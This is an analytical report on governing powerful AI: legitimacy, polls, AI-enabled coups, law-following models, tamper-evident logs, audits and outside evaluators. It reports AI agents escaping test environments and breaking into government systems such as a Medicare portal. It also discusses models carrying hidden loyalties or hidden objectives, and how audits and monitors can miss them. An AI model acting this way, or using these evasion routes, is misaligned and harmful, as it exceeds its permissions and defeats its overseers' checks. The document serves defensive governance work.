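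The time limit matters more when research speeds up. At ten times the old pace, a six-month term would cover five years' worth of research, and a term of about 18 days would cover six months' worth. Emergency authority for a holder should therefore permit only a specified act and lapse within weeks unless a legislature renews it. Someone other than the holder should also grant it, as with the Roman dictator, so a company should not be able to declare an emergency and then act on its own declaration.

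### What a good process should achieve

Bostrom and colleagues wrote their paper to help people with different politics assess plans for governing superintelligent AI. They ask how the arrival of such AI should change the priorities a person already has, without defending one theory of justice. They call this a "vector field" approach because it gives a direction of change from many starting points. For example, if 0.1% of a state's income could give everyone in the world an excellent life, someone who cares only slightly about foreign aid should care more that the state gives something. They sort their desiderata, or desirable features of policy, into four groups.

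| Group | Desirable features |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Rapid progress towards safe and useful AI; affordable safety techniques that developers actually use; the ability to take drastic measures if a failure to cooperate would otherwise end in catastrophe; little chaos or conflict |
| Allocation | Some benefit for everyone exposed to the risk; a small share of resources for any widely acceptable aim that is cheap to satisfy; enough continuity to limit upheaval in who holds wealth and power |
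| Population | No mistreatment of digital minds that can feel; coordinated decisions about creating new beings |
| Process | Wisdom, technical understanding and a willingness to think from first principles; fast decisions, or the power to slow AI down; laws and norms that can adapt |

Several of these conflict. Rapid progress leaves less time for safety work. Drastic measures against catastrophe might mean worldwide surveillance or a single authority over all states, the kind of concentrated power that continuity is meant to limit. Bostrom and colleagues also want societies to be able to change constitutions quickly and impose global arrangements faster than treaties allow. Whoever controls the AI could use the same speed to rewrite the rules in their own favour. Bostrom and colleagues allow for slowing AI instead, so that ordinary institutions can keep up.

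If digital minds gained the vote and could copy themselves, they could soon outnumber human voters. A democracy would then have to deny them equal votes, restrict the creation of new voters, or let political power go to whoever pays for the most copies.

The paper leaves consent, participation and accountability off its list of process features and discusses them instead as principles that AI might undermine. For example, an AI "super-persuader" could talk almost anyone into almost any deal, so agreement would no longer show that a deal was fair. People might need AI advisers of their own before their consent counted. Participation might lose some of its value if AI could work out what everyone knows and wants. These are serious possibilities, but a government or company with such AI has an obvious interest in concluding that the public's views no longer matter.

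The list is therefore more useful for judging whether a decision is competent and its outcome good than for judging whether the decision-maker had the right to make it. It also does not rank its aims for cases where they conflict. *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the paper for never indicating how much of what matters it covers.

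### When overseers cannot follow the advice

Rost argues that theories of government depend on a rarely stated assumption that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable powers of understanding. Citizens cannot accept or reject a justification they cannot follow, contest an abuse they cannot recognise, or judge a record they cannot assess.

Central banks show how oversight can work when overseers know somewhat less than the people they oversee. Bankers know more about money than most legislators do, but legislators have their own economists. They can see whether inflation met its target, question the governor and appoint a different one. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work, so legislators may be able to replace the governor of a secretive bank. An AI far more capable than its overseers would weaken all of these checks at once, because each depends on the overseers being able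 to tell whether the AI is doing well. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning that no human mind could follow even if it were fully visible. Better tools may solve the first problem but not the second.

One objection is that Rost judges a superhuman ruler by standards designed for humans, which it was bound to fail. Rost answers that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that the standards can distinguish between human institutions, but not that they suit a superhuman one. Robert Dahl's classic case against rule by wise guardians rested partly on the claim that no human could know enough for the job. An AI might know enough, but people who care only about results would still need some way to check them, and a sufficiently capable AI could influence the measures they use.

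Rost mainly considers an AI that itself holds authority. A government or company would more likely have human leaders who take an AI's advice, which appears to keep the right to decide in human hands. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took this approach in 2016, when it let judges consult scores from software that predicts reoffending but not treat them as decisive. This approach works as long as judges can form their own view. When a president or chief executive cannot tell whether an AI's plan is sound, the AI in effect makes the decision, even if a human signs it. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) notes that legal standards for delegation, giving reasons and judicial review are still tied to human officials. A court that asks a leader to justify an AI's plan may get an explanation written by the same AI.

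The remedy depends on the cause of the gap. If overseers are behind only because they lack the holder's AI, the holder can give legislators, courts and affected foreign governments comparable systems, ideally from another developer so that one flaw doesn't mislead everyone. If no human can follow the AI's reasoning, a second AI's opinion would be just as hard to check. Rost suggests using such systems only where people can assess the outcomes, and having several check one another. That restriction would rule out many one-off decisions with slow results, where good advice would be most valuable. The holder could also publish its predictions before it acts. Overseers who have gone a year without rejecting or changing any AI-backed plan have probably stopped scrutinizing such plans.

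Many people are wary of AI systems much weaker than this. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, only 34% of respondents would let AI assist with hiring even if a person made the final decision, and 26% would let it assist with parole.

### Whom the public trusts

Polls show whose decisions people are likely to accept, although they cannot give anyone the right to decide. American AI companies start with little public trust. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In Anthropic's own survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, which Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* summarises, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI.

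The public doesn't trust government more than companies to handle AI. In a February 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 67% of US adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Between 2024 and 2026, distrust of the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The presidency changed parties in that time, so people may be judging whoever is in office more than the institution. A lasting grant of authority to the government would pass to later leaders, whom many of the grant's supporters would distrust.

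Yet most Americans still want public rules for AI. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. About eight in ten think it is very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and that few saw either party as better at handling it.

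*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration rejected a slowdown, citing competition with China. Elected leaders may overrule a poll and answer for it at the next election, but that check is weak on AI, which ranked last of 13 issues in a survey of 1,502 registered voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), which describes the survey, also reports that voters of both parties said the public should decide AI's future rather than Silicon Valley billionaires. That answer is easy to give when the alternative is billionaires, and the politician Alex Bores's new advocacy organisation commissioned the survey.

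None of this represents people in other countries, who may well want faster progress. Across the countries in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 59% of respondents said in 2025 that AI products do more good than harm, and Southeast Asian countries were among the most optimistic.

### Ways to obtain authority

Legislation gives the clearest authority, and its slowness matters less if legislators act before any government or company has such an AI. They could list acts that no company or agency may carry out without a vote, such as releasing an organism that spreads by itself, and set deadlines for those votes. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports majority support for a much broader proposal, a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence, though the outlet is openly progressive and support in a poll doesn't mean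 the bill will pass.

Courts can demand reasons and block unlawful acts, but they usually wait for someone to sue. People can sue in time only if they know what the government or company with the AI is planning. A late ruling may not be able to undo the harm; for example, it cannot bring back mosquitoes that have already escaped.

In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen residents hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. O'Sullivan would give such assemblies real authority over contentious uses of AI, such as a city's use of facial recognition. Companies have tried related methods. In 2023 Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The resulting principles overlapped only about half with Anthropic's own, and a model trained on them performed about as well as one trained on Anthropic's.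 The same year, Meta and Stanford University brought together more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to deliberate on how chatbots should behave, so people outside a company's home country can also take part.

*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's experiment that the company knew public input was possible and would produce different principles, but kept the authority to write them. Publishing the result made the company more transparent without giving it democratic authorisation. The article proposes that the public directly help draft the documents that govern AI training. Still, writing rules for a chatbot is far easier than deciding within a week about a secret and dangerous discovery. An assembly would be more useful if it met beforehand to settle general questions, such as how much risk to outsiders a medical benefit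 could justify.

The European Union offers a partial model for consulting foreign states. National parliaments have eight weeks to object that a proposed EU law should be left to individual countries. If the objections represent a third of the parliaments' votes, the European Commission must review the proposal, although it may still go ahead. Twelve parliaments triggered a review in 2012, and the Commission withdrew its proposal, but it attributed this to a lack of support among member governments. A government or company with the AI could give affected states similar notice and publish its reply to their objections. If research were ten times faster, eight weeks of it would equal about a year and a half at the old pace, but only the disputed decision would have to wait.

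A government can put these procedures into law. A company can't, but it can ask a government to do so, and it can sign contracts that forbid it to act before it has approval. If either one consults people only after it has bred the mosquitoes and booked the aircraft, it is probably looking for endorsement rather than genuinely consulting them.

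## Prevent the capability from being used to seize power

A court order to stop a president or chief executive works only if police officers, officials and engineers side with the court. A leader whose AI could do those people's jobs might ignore the order. This could lead to power concentration, in which very few people control a society or the world without the usual checks. Solving misalignment would not remove this danger and might increase it, because an AI that reliably does what its owner wants would also help an owner who wants to seize power.

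### Why rulers have needed other people

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within three hours, 190 lawmakers had reached the chamber and voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it said the lawmakers were able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Yoon was the soldiers' lawful commander, but he needed hundreds of them to act quickly against their parliament, and many of them didn't do so.

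Rulers depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, clerks can deliberately lose paperwork, and officials can warn journalists. Workers can strike, which also reduces the tax revenue that pays for the army. A leader who expects enough people to refuse usually won't try to seize power.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this point from coups to ordinary government. It argues that economies and states have served people fairly well only because they needed people to take part. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. People could lose power without anyone plotting it, because each ministry and company would replace them with cheaper machines for its own reasons, and any that held back would lose out to the others.

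Oil states are a partial test of this argument. Many governments that live on oil revenue have felt little need to bargain with taxpayers, but Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions might therefore survive when a government no longer needs to bargain with taxpayers. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army and ministries, and AI could remove that need too.

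Power is also spread among countries and companies. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. Anyone who wants to dominate the world today needs many allies, but a government or company with a large and growing technological lead might need very few. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that checks and balances that developed over centuries at human speed will carry over to AI. Zershaaneh Qureshi reports that Hadshar thinks extreme power concentration could come without a coup, in a country where elections still happen but no longer matter much.

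### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

*AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report by Hadshar, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, describes how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to take power illegitimately, even in an established democracy. It identifies three risk factors.

The first risk is AI that is loyal only to an institution's leaders. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow the leader's orders, and would then no longer need human supporters. This loyalty need not be secret. Most organisations want tools that do what the boss asks, and an army may buy obedient machines because it considers them reliable. Each replacement looks harmless on its own, but eventually too few people remain to stop the leader by refusing orders.

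The second is hidden loyalty. An AI could appear to serve its users and the law while secretly serving whoever tampered with its training, most likely a senior figure at the company that built it. The company might then sell that AI to the army. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, so one act of tampering might affect every later model.

The third is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. A few people inside an AI project might be the only ones with superhuman help in areas such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. This could happen without anyone outside knowing, because the organisation that built an AI system can use it internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, which is called internal deployment. An executive who once needed a thousand engineers, any of whom might have objected, could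 use a thousand copies of an AI instead.

These factors reinforce one another. Someone with exclusive access could have AI insert a hidden loyalty without involving an engineer who might report it. That loyalty could then give that person influence over armed forces the company doesn't own.

Such a coup faces real obstacles. Weapons and robots take time to build, and other people may notice. The plotter also has to trust the AI completely, because giving it an army and dismissing the humans who could have restrained it would make it easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself. That risk would make a sensible person hesitate, but people who attempt coups are not always cautious.

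### How likely it is

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post of 26 November that links to Forethought's newsletter, gives the most specific estimates. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment, so that AI does what its controllers intend. If there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, this scenario adds about 12 percentage points to the overall risk. The overall risk also includes any chance of such control if either assumption fails.

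More than half of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes led by company heads add up to only about 8%. The post rates them lower chiefly because the government of the company's home country would probably notice the danger and could use its own power to stop the company.

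The figures are largely judgement, and the post gives wide ranges for them. They combine gut estimates of the totals with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can help someone find inconsistencies in their thinking, but it adds no evidence about the world. Small changes in the inputs can also change the result a lot. If a route needs four things to go wrong, its chance is about 6% when each has a 50% chance, and 24% when each has a 70% chance. There is little historical precedent to base the estimates on, because nobody has ever controlled the whole of humanity.

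The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total because others can examine the reason for it. The ranking would change if governments lost the ability to restrain companies. According to Cotra, this could happen if one company's AI were far ahead of all others, because the police and armed forces might then depend on that company for protection against its own technology.

A government may also be unwilling to restrain a company. After President Trump and AI executives signed their joint safety commitment at the White House, *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (Basu, 2026) described the president and the industry as partners in an enormous economic and technological bet. A president who shares in a company's success has less reason to notice that it has become too strong, even if neither is plotting to seize power.

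### Written rules on legitimate use

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI projects adopt and enforce rules against misuse, and that governments set principles for their own use of advanced AI. The government or company should write these rules before it has the capability, when nobody knows whom they will constrain. The rules should forbid specific acts rather than judge motives, because people who seize power usually claim good motives. For example, they should forbid using the AI to keep an official in office beyond the legal term, spy on political opponents, evade a court order, or give a model a hidden loyalty.

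The holder should next test the rules on hard cases. For example, police can legitimately ask AI to investigate a politician for bribery, so the rule against spying on opponents might allow such investigations if a judge issues a warrant and the legislature receives a report afterwards. The holder should then publish the rules, choose someone outside its management to interpret them, and protect employees who report a breach. A company can put the rules into its contracts and its instructions for training models, and a government can make them law.

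The people most able to defeat written rules are those who can rewrite them, such as a company's board or a governing majority. Rules that no outsider can enforce, like the White House commitment, are even easier to ignore. A late change to a definition is a bad sign, especially if it permits something a leader already wanted to do. It is also a bad sign if whoever interprets the rules has turned down many requests from junior employees and none from executives.

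### Models that obey the law before their owner

If a company's leader breaks the rules, an AI that refuses to help could still prevent the harm. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this kind of "law-following AI". *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises the proposal as a general duty on AI agents to obey the law, even when breaking it would serve the people they work for. It draws on the law of agency. A human employee who commits fraud on a manager's orders is still responsible for the fraud. Without that rule, employers could profit from crimes committed by their staff. An AI agent with no duty to obey the law would give employers the same opportunity.

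A developer would first decide which laws take priority, probably starting with those on violence, elections and the limits of each public office. It would then train the model to refuse unlawful orders from its owner, including orders that come with a plausible excuse. Testers would pose as the chief executive or the president to see whether rank changes the model's answer. When it is unclear whether an order is lawful, the safest default is probably for the model to decline and refer the question to a named lawyer or a court. A model that went further and acted against its owner would itself be dangerous, since it could be wrong about the law.

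Human laws also leave gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. A person may lawfully watch a public street, but millions of AI agents watching every street could follow each opposition politician all day, perhaps without breaking any law. Many offences also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to an AI. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naïve to assume that the legal order will adapt by itself, so legislators would need to close these gaps before anyone relied on law-following AI.

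A government can also change the law. *The Legal Path to Autocracy* (Pousadela, 2026) describes how Zimbabwe's President Emmerson Mnangagwa signed a constitutional amendment in July that lengthened the current terms of president and parliament from five years to seven, moving the next general election from 2028 to 2030. A law-following AI that ran Zimbabwe's elections would have followed the new schedule.

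A developer could instead train the model to obey the constitution as it stood on a certain date. The model would resist tyrants, but it would also resist constitutional reforms that later voters wanted, and the developer would in effect have a veto over both. A narrower rule might work better. If a change extends the power of the person who approved it, the model could treat the change as uncertain until an independent court confirms it. This still fails if that person has chosen the judges.

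Anyone who can retrain the model can make it stop refusing unlawful requests, so this safeguard depends on controls over training. Testers should regularly send the model the same unlawful requests under different people's names. If it refuses an intern but obeys the chief executive, or refuses less often after an update that nobody can explain, someone has probably weakened the safeguard.

### Limits on unrestricted internal models

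AI developers train their products to refuse dangerous requests, but they often keep versions without that training. Researchers need these versions to measure, for example, how much a model could help someone make a weapon. Such a version would also help an insider who wanted to seize power, because it would not refuse.

The holder should make the restricted version the default for all its staff, including executives, and keep a list of every unrestricted copy. A team that needs an unrestricted copy should apply to use it for a specific project and a fixed period, and should run it on isolated machines with a cap on computing power. Another team should monitor how it is used. Researchers often need only some of the restrictions lifted. For example, a group that studies vaccines may need a model that discusses viruses freely, but not one that will help rig an election.

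System administrators or a thief with the model weights could get around these limits. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing power than training it, so anyone who has the weights and some chips can make an unrestricted copy. The holder should guard the weights even more closely than the copies it runs. It should also investigate if its chips are doing more work than the approved projects require. The limits can fail less visibly when teams renew temporary permissions every month, because the exception has then become normal practice.

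### Shared authority over training and access

No one person should be able to change what the most powerful model obeys or who can use it. The government or company can enforce this by setting up its computers so that a training run won't start until several people have entered their own keys. These people need to have different bosses, because a chief executive who could dismiss all of them would in effect control every key. The approvals could be divided as follows.

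| Act | Who must approve it in a company | Who must approve it in a government |
|---|---|---|
| Change whom or what a model obeys | The heads of research and security, and a director from outside the company | The agency that runs the project, and a court or legislative committee |
| Give a team an unrestricted copy | The head of security and a separate safety committee | The head of the agency and its independent inspector |
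| Move a large share of the chips to a secret project | The whole board | The minister and the legislature's intelligence committee |
| Suspend these rules in an emergency | The board, which must tell a regulator within a day | The legislature, or its leaders from the main parties until it can meet |

Shared authority works only if it extends to the most senior leader. In an American nuclear missile crew, two officers have to act together to launch, which protects against one who goes rogue. But the rule doesn't protect against a rogue president, who can order a launch alone.

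The approvers may also collude, or a leader may wait for them to retire and replace them with friends. A regulator should worry if seats stay empty for months, or if the same few people approve long technical requests within minutes. It should also re-examine any request that failed once and then passed after some approvers were replaced.

### Records that insiders cannot alter

Investigators can find out who broke a rule only if nobody could edit the evidence. The holder should record every training run, every change to the training data, every use of the weights and every request to its most powerful internal models. It can protect these records with cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from text. Any change to the text produces a different code.

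Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose the log has 100 entries and someone alters entry 40. Its hash changes, so it no longer matches the copy in entry 41. The culprit could recalculate every hash from there to the end, but the last hash would differ from the original. If the holder sends the latest hash each day to a court, a regulator and a university, anyone can compare the log with their copies. These outsiders hold only the hashes, so they learn no secrets.

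This method reveals changes, but it can't reveal work that nobody recorded. Inspectors can look for missing work by comparing the log with electricity use and chip activity. If a data centre has 10,000 busy chips and the log accounts for 9,000, somebody should explain the other 1,000. Unexplained gaps are suspicious, especially around a leadership dispute. Whoever controls the machines that write the log is best placed to defeat the system, and that may now be an AI agent as easily as a human administrator.

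Someone also has to read the records of what the AI agents do. Görgen describes how OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026 without the company noticing. No human team could read all the records of a million agents, so AI will have to do most of the reading. That AI should come from another developer, because otherwise an AI with a hidden loyalty may end up checking its own work.

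### Audits for hidden loyalties

To find a hidden loyalty in a model, auditors can search its training data for examples that favour a particular person or organisation. They can also give the model thousands of pairs of requests that are identical except for a name, such as a plan to investigate the chief executive and a plan to investigate a rival, and compare the quality of the work. They can also examine the model's internal calculations for signs that it treats someone as special. They should then check that the version in use has the same hash as the one they tested.

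In a related exercise in 2025, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is good evidence that auditors need deep access, but weaker evidence of how well they would do against a determined insider, because the teams knew there was something to find and the hidden objective was not loyalty to a person.

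Repeating an audit adds limited protection because a technique that fooled the first audit will probably fool the later ones. If each audit finds a hidden loyalty 80% of the time, the chance that one escapes four audits could be close to 20%. If the audits were independent, it would be less than 0.2% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Using different auditors with different methods would lower the chance of missing one. The hardest loyalty to find would be one that affects the model's behaviour only in a rare situation that no tester thinks to create.

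The developer is the party most able to defeat an audit, because it controls the data and the access. A foreign intelligence service that had tampered with the model might also succeed, without the developer knowing. The holder can test its auditors by having a separate team occasionally plant harmless hidden loyalties in test models. If the auditors miss half of them, a clean report on the real model is only weak evidence that it has no hidden loyalties.

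### Cotra's two proposals

In June 2026 Cotra proposed two rules for AI companies. The first would require a company to offer for sale any model it uses internally. The second would require it to train its models to obey the law instead of the company, and to have internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them to do otherwise. Cotra had considered trying to keep several companies at the same level, but a tighter race would leave each of them less time for safety.

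The first rule is meant to prevent exclusive access. If the government, newspapers and rival companies can all buy the AI that a company's executives use, the executives lose much of their advantage. But criminals and terrorists could buy it too. A model that finds security holes helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, and in biology an attacker might need to succeed only once. Selling first to governments, auditors and security firms would reduce this risk, but it would give a good deal of power to whoever chose the approved buyers.

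A right to buy the company's models also would not guarantee customers the same capability as the company. The company may run a million copies while its customers can afford a few hundred. It may sell a restricted version and use an unrestricted one. It may also delay sales. If progress were ten times faster, a company that sold each model three months after starting to use it would be ahead of its customers by what used to be two and a half years of progress. The rule would therefore need to set a deadline of days and guarantee public bodies some computing power. But such a short deadline would leave less time to test each model before outsiders could use it.

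Selling the AI to everyone would not remove hidden loyalties and could spread them, because a model that secretly served the chief executive would then be working in every ministry. The first rule would therefore not be enough without the second.

The second rule constrains a company more than a government, because a government can change the law or order exceptions. A ministry might cite national security to demand a version without legal restrictions, and classify the order so that nobody could challenge it in court. In a comment on Cotra's essay, a reader, Linch, argued that partial or full nationalisation is more likely than a company overpowering the state. The executive branch would then have great control over what AI companies align their models to. If Linch is right, the rule would also need limits on what the executive can order.

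Both rules need a third party to verify that companies comply. That party would need protection from the government, or a president could use it to check on companies but not on the presidency.

### When the holder is a head of government

A president or prime minister who wants to seize power already commands the armed forces and can classify information, appoint officials and, in some countries, pardon them. Such a leader only has to escape the limits on these powers, and each step may look like ordinary administration.

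In a modern army, an order passes from the head of government through ministers, generals and junior officers to the soldiers who carry it out. All of them can refuse an order that is plainly unlawful, and many armed forces require them to. If AI replaced everyone below the head of government, a single willing person could send forces against a parliament without the hesitation that soldiers showed when they were sent against South Korea's lawmakers.

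Making military AI obey the chain of command would solve the problem Cotra raises of an army whose AI is loyal to the company that made it, which would be like an army staffed by foreign double agents. But that AI would also obey a president with bad intentions. Law-following AI is an attempt to avoid both dangers, because it would carry out lawful orders and refuse the rest. Commanders will object that an enemy could exploit the time a weapon takes to check whether an order is lawful, which is a reasonable concern in a fast battle.

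It may be best to apply different rules to military AI at home and abroad. For combat against a foreign army, the AI could follow the normal chain of command, with lawyers reviewing the types of mission beforehand and the records afterwards. For any use of force inside the country, or against legislators, judges or election officials, it could require approval from a second branch of government. This requirement would hardly hinder an army in a war. The definition of domestic force would have to include responses to riots and terrorist attacks, since a leader who wanted to misuse the army would probably claim to be responding to one.

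Before a government automates its forces, it can plan to keep enough human soldiers near the capital that their refusal to join a coup would still matter. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's AI can't compromise every system. An emergency switch that disables the automated forces is useful only if no single person controls it, because that person could turn off half the army and use the other half to seize power.

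Companies have tried to set their own limits. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which led to a public dispute. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call it a warning shot for how AI may concentrate power. People disagreed about whether a company was protecting citizens from their government or unelected executives were overruling elected leaders. Either way, a contract is poor protection because the government can find a more willing supplier. A statute would bind the government whichever company it used, and legislators would have a say in it.

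In a democracy, most warning signs of a power grab are public. Security agencies may cut their human staff quickly while the offices that oversee them stay vacant. A leader may repeatedly renew emergency powers or rely on secret legal opinions. The clearest sign would be a request for AI that is loyal to the current president personally rather than to whoever lawfully holds the office.

An autocracy has few of these checks, and its leader is unlikely to welcome new ones. Generals and party officials might, out of self-interest. They are safe only as long as the leader needs them, and an AI that served the leader alone would make them dispensable. They would have to insist on shared control of the AI before the leader could manage without them.

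## Let outsiders see and check

Divided keys, tamper-evident logs and audits for hidden loyalties protect outsiders only if some of them can check that the organisation's leaders use these safeguards. Outsiders may also notice mistakes that staff have grown used to. But each inspector is another person who could leak the technology, so the organisation has to decide what to reveal, to whom and how soon.

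### Why rules should not wait for a public release

Most product safety rules apply when a company sells something, because a faulty car can't hurt a customer while it is still in the factory. An AI that does research can have its largest effects before anyone outside the company can buy it. If AI has greatly sped up a company's research and the company keeps a new model to itself for six months, it may have used that model to build a successor by the day of release. A safety report published that day would describe a model the company no longer relied on.

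Models can also do damage outside the company before release. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments.

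Waiting until a model's release to test it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell how fast AI is improving. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe conflicting evidence in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Anthropic's own tests suggest that AI began improving faster with its Mythos models, while independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Outside testers who get a model only when customers do can't tell whether the company has a better one it hasn't released.

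A disclosure rule could instead apply when a company starts a very large training run, first gives a model to its own researchers, or lets a model run experiments unsupervised. Developers change their models too often for a regulator to read a full report on every change. The regulator could ask for a full assessment whenever a model reaches a new level of capability, and a short report each month in between.

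### What to disclose, and to whom

The indicators GovAI wants companies to report would show outsiders how fast research is moving. Outsiders also need to know which models are in use and what has gone wrong. A holder could divide the information like this.

| Information | Who gets it | When |
|---|---|---|
| How much research AI leads, and the pace of progress | The public gets ranges; a regulator gets the data | Monthly |
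| Which unreleased models staff use, and what those models may do | A regulator, with a summary for the legislature | Before first use and after any large change |
| Break-ins, escapes from isolation and tampering with monitors | Victims and a regulator, then the public | Victims within hours, the regulator within days, the public once the flaw is closed |
| High-stakes uses, such as weapons research or letting AI direct the training of its successor | A regulator, a legislative committee and, for security matters, a security agency | Before the work starts |

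A company can't hire or intimidate the whole public, but anything it tells the public also reaches its rivals. A regulator can compare several companies and punish the careless ones, though some of its staff may hope to work for those companies later. Legislators can change the law and question ministers as well as executives, but few have the technical knowledge to spot an evasive answer. A security agency is good at keeping secrets and catching spies. But it may also want the capability for its own operations, and if it is the only outsider that knows about the capability, it can help a president hide it from anyone who might object.

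Secrecy is easier to justify for methods than for results. A rival that learned a faster way to train models could use it within weeks, but it would find little to copy in learning that AI leads 26% of a company's research tasks. A high figure might still frighten a rival government into a race. Some outsiders therefore need to see the methods too, under strict conditions, to judge whether a reassuring figure is true.

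Inspectors are also a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March 2026 and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses. Inspectors could read the most sensitive material only on the holder's premises. If thousands of employees already have access, this adds little risk.

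### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

A government that doesn't know about a break-in can't check which records the intruder opened or warn other agencies with similar systems. If the agent had left a way to get back in, someone would have had three months to use it.

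Reporting deadlines would solve only part of this problem. They usually start when a company discovers an incident, and OpenAI had failed to notice its agents' intrusions into American government websites. A deadline therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor the agents. The company should also tell the victim first, even before it understands what happened. If OpenAI had promptly told an office in California, Australia would still have depended on that office to pass on the news.

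### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside inspector who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would admit such evaluators and called on other frontier companies to do the same.

Outside testers have often had only limited time with a finished model. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and use it, and question staff directly. They could find out, for example, whether researchers started using a model before the safety team finished testing it. They could also check whether a company is keeping a promise to limit the speed of development. But they may miss work that staff deliberately hide, and a company can follow its safety procedures even if those procedures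 are inadequate.

On 18 September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was also working with the evaluator SecureBio and holding early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

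Anthropic gave the six-member METR team workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. But Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive information.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set. Publishing that disagreement is some evidence of METR's independence. However, the review came out nearly four months after 15 July, which would be too late if research were moving much faster.

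METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state which important evidence was missing. But METR and Anthropic's researchers were themselves unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. A second opinion would have been most useful on these points, but readers had to trust METR's judgement.

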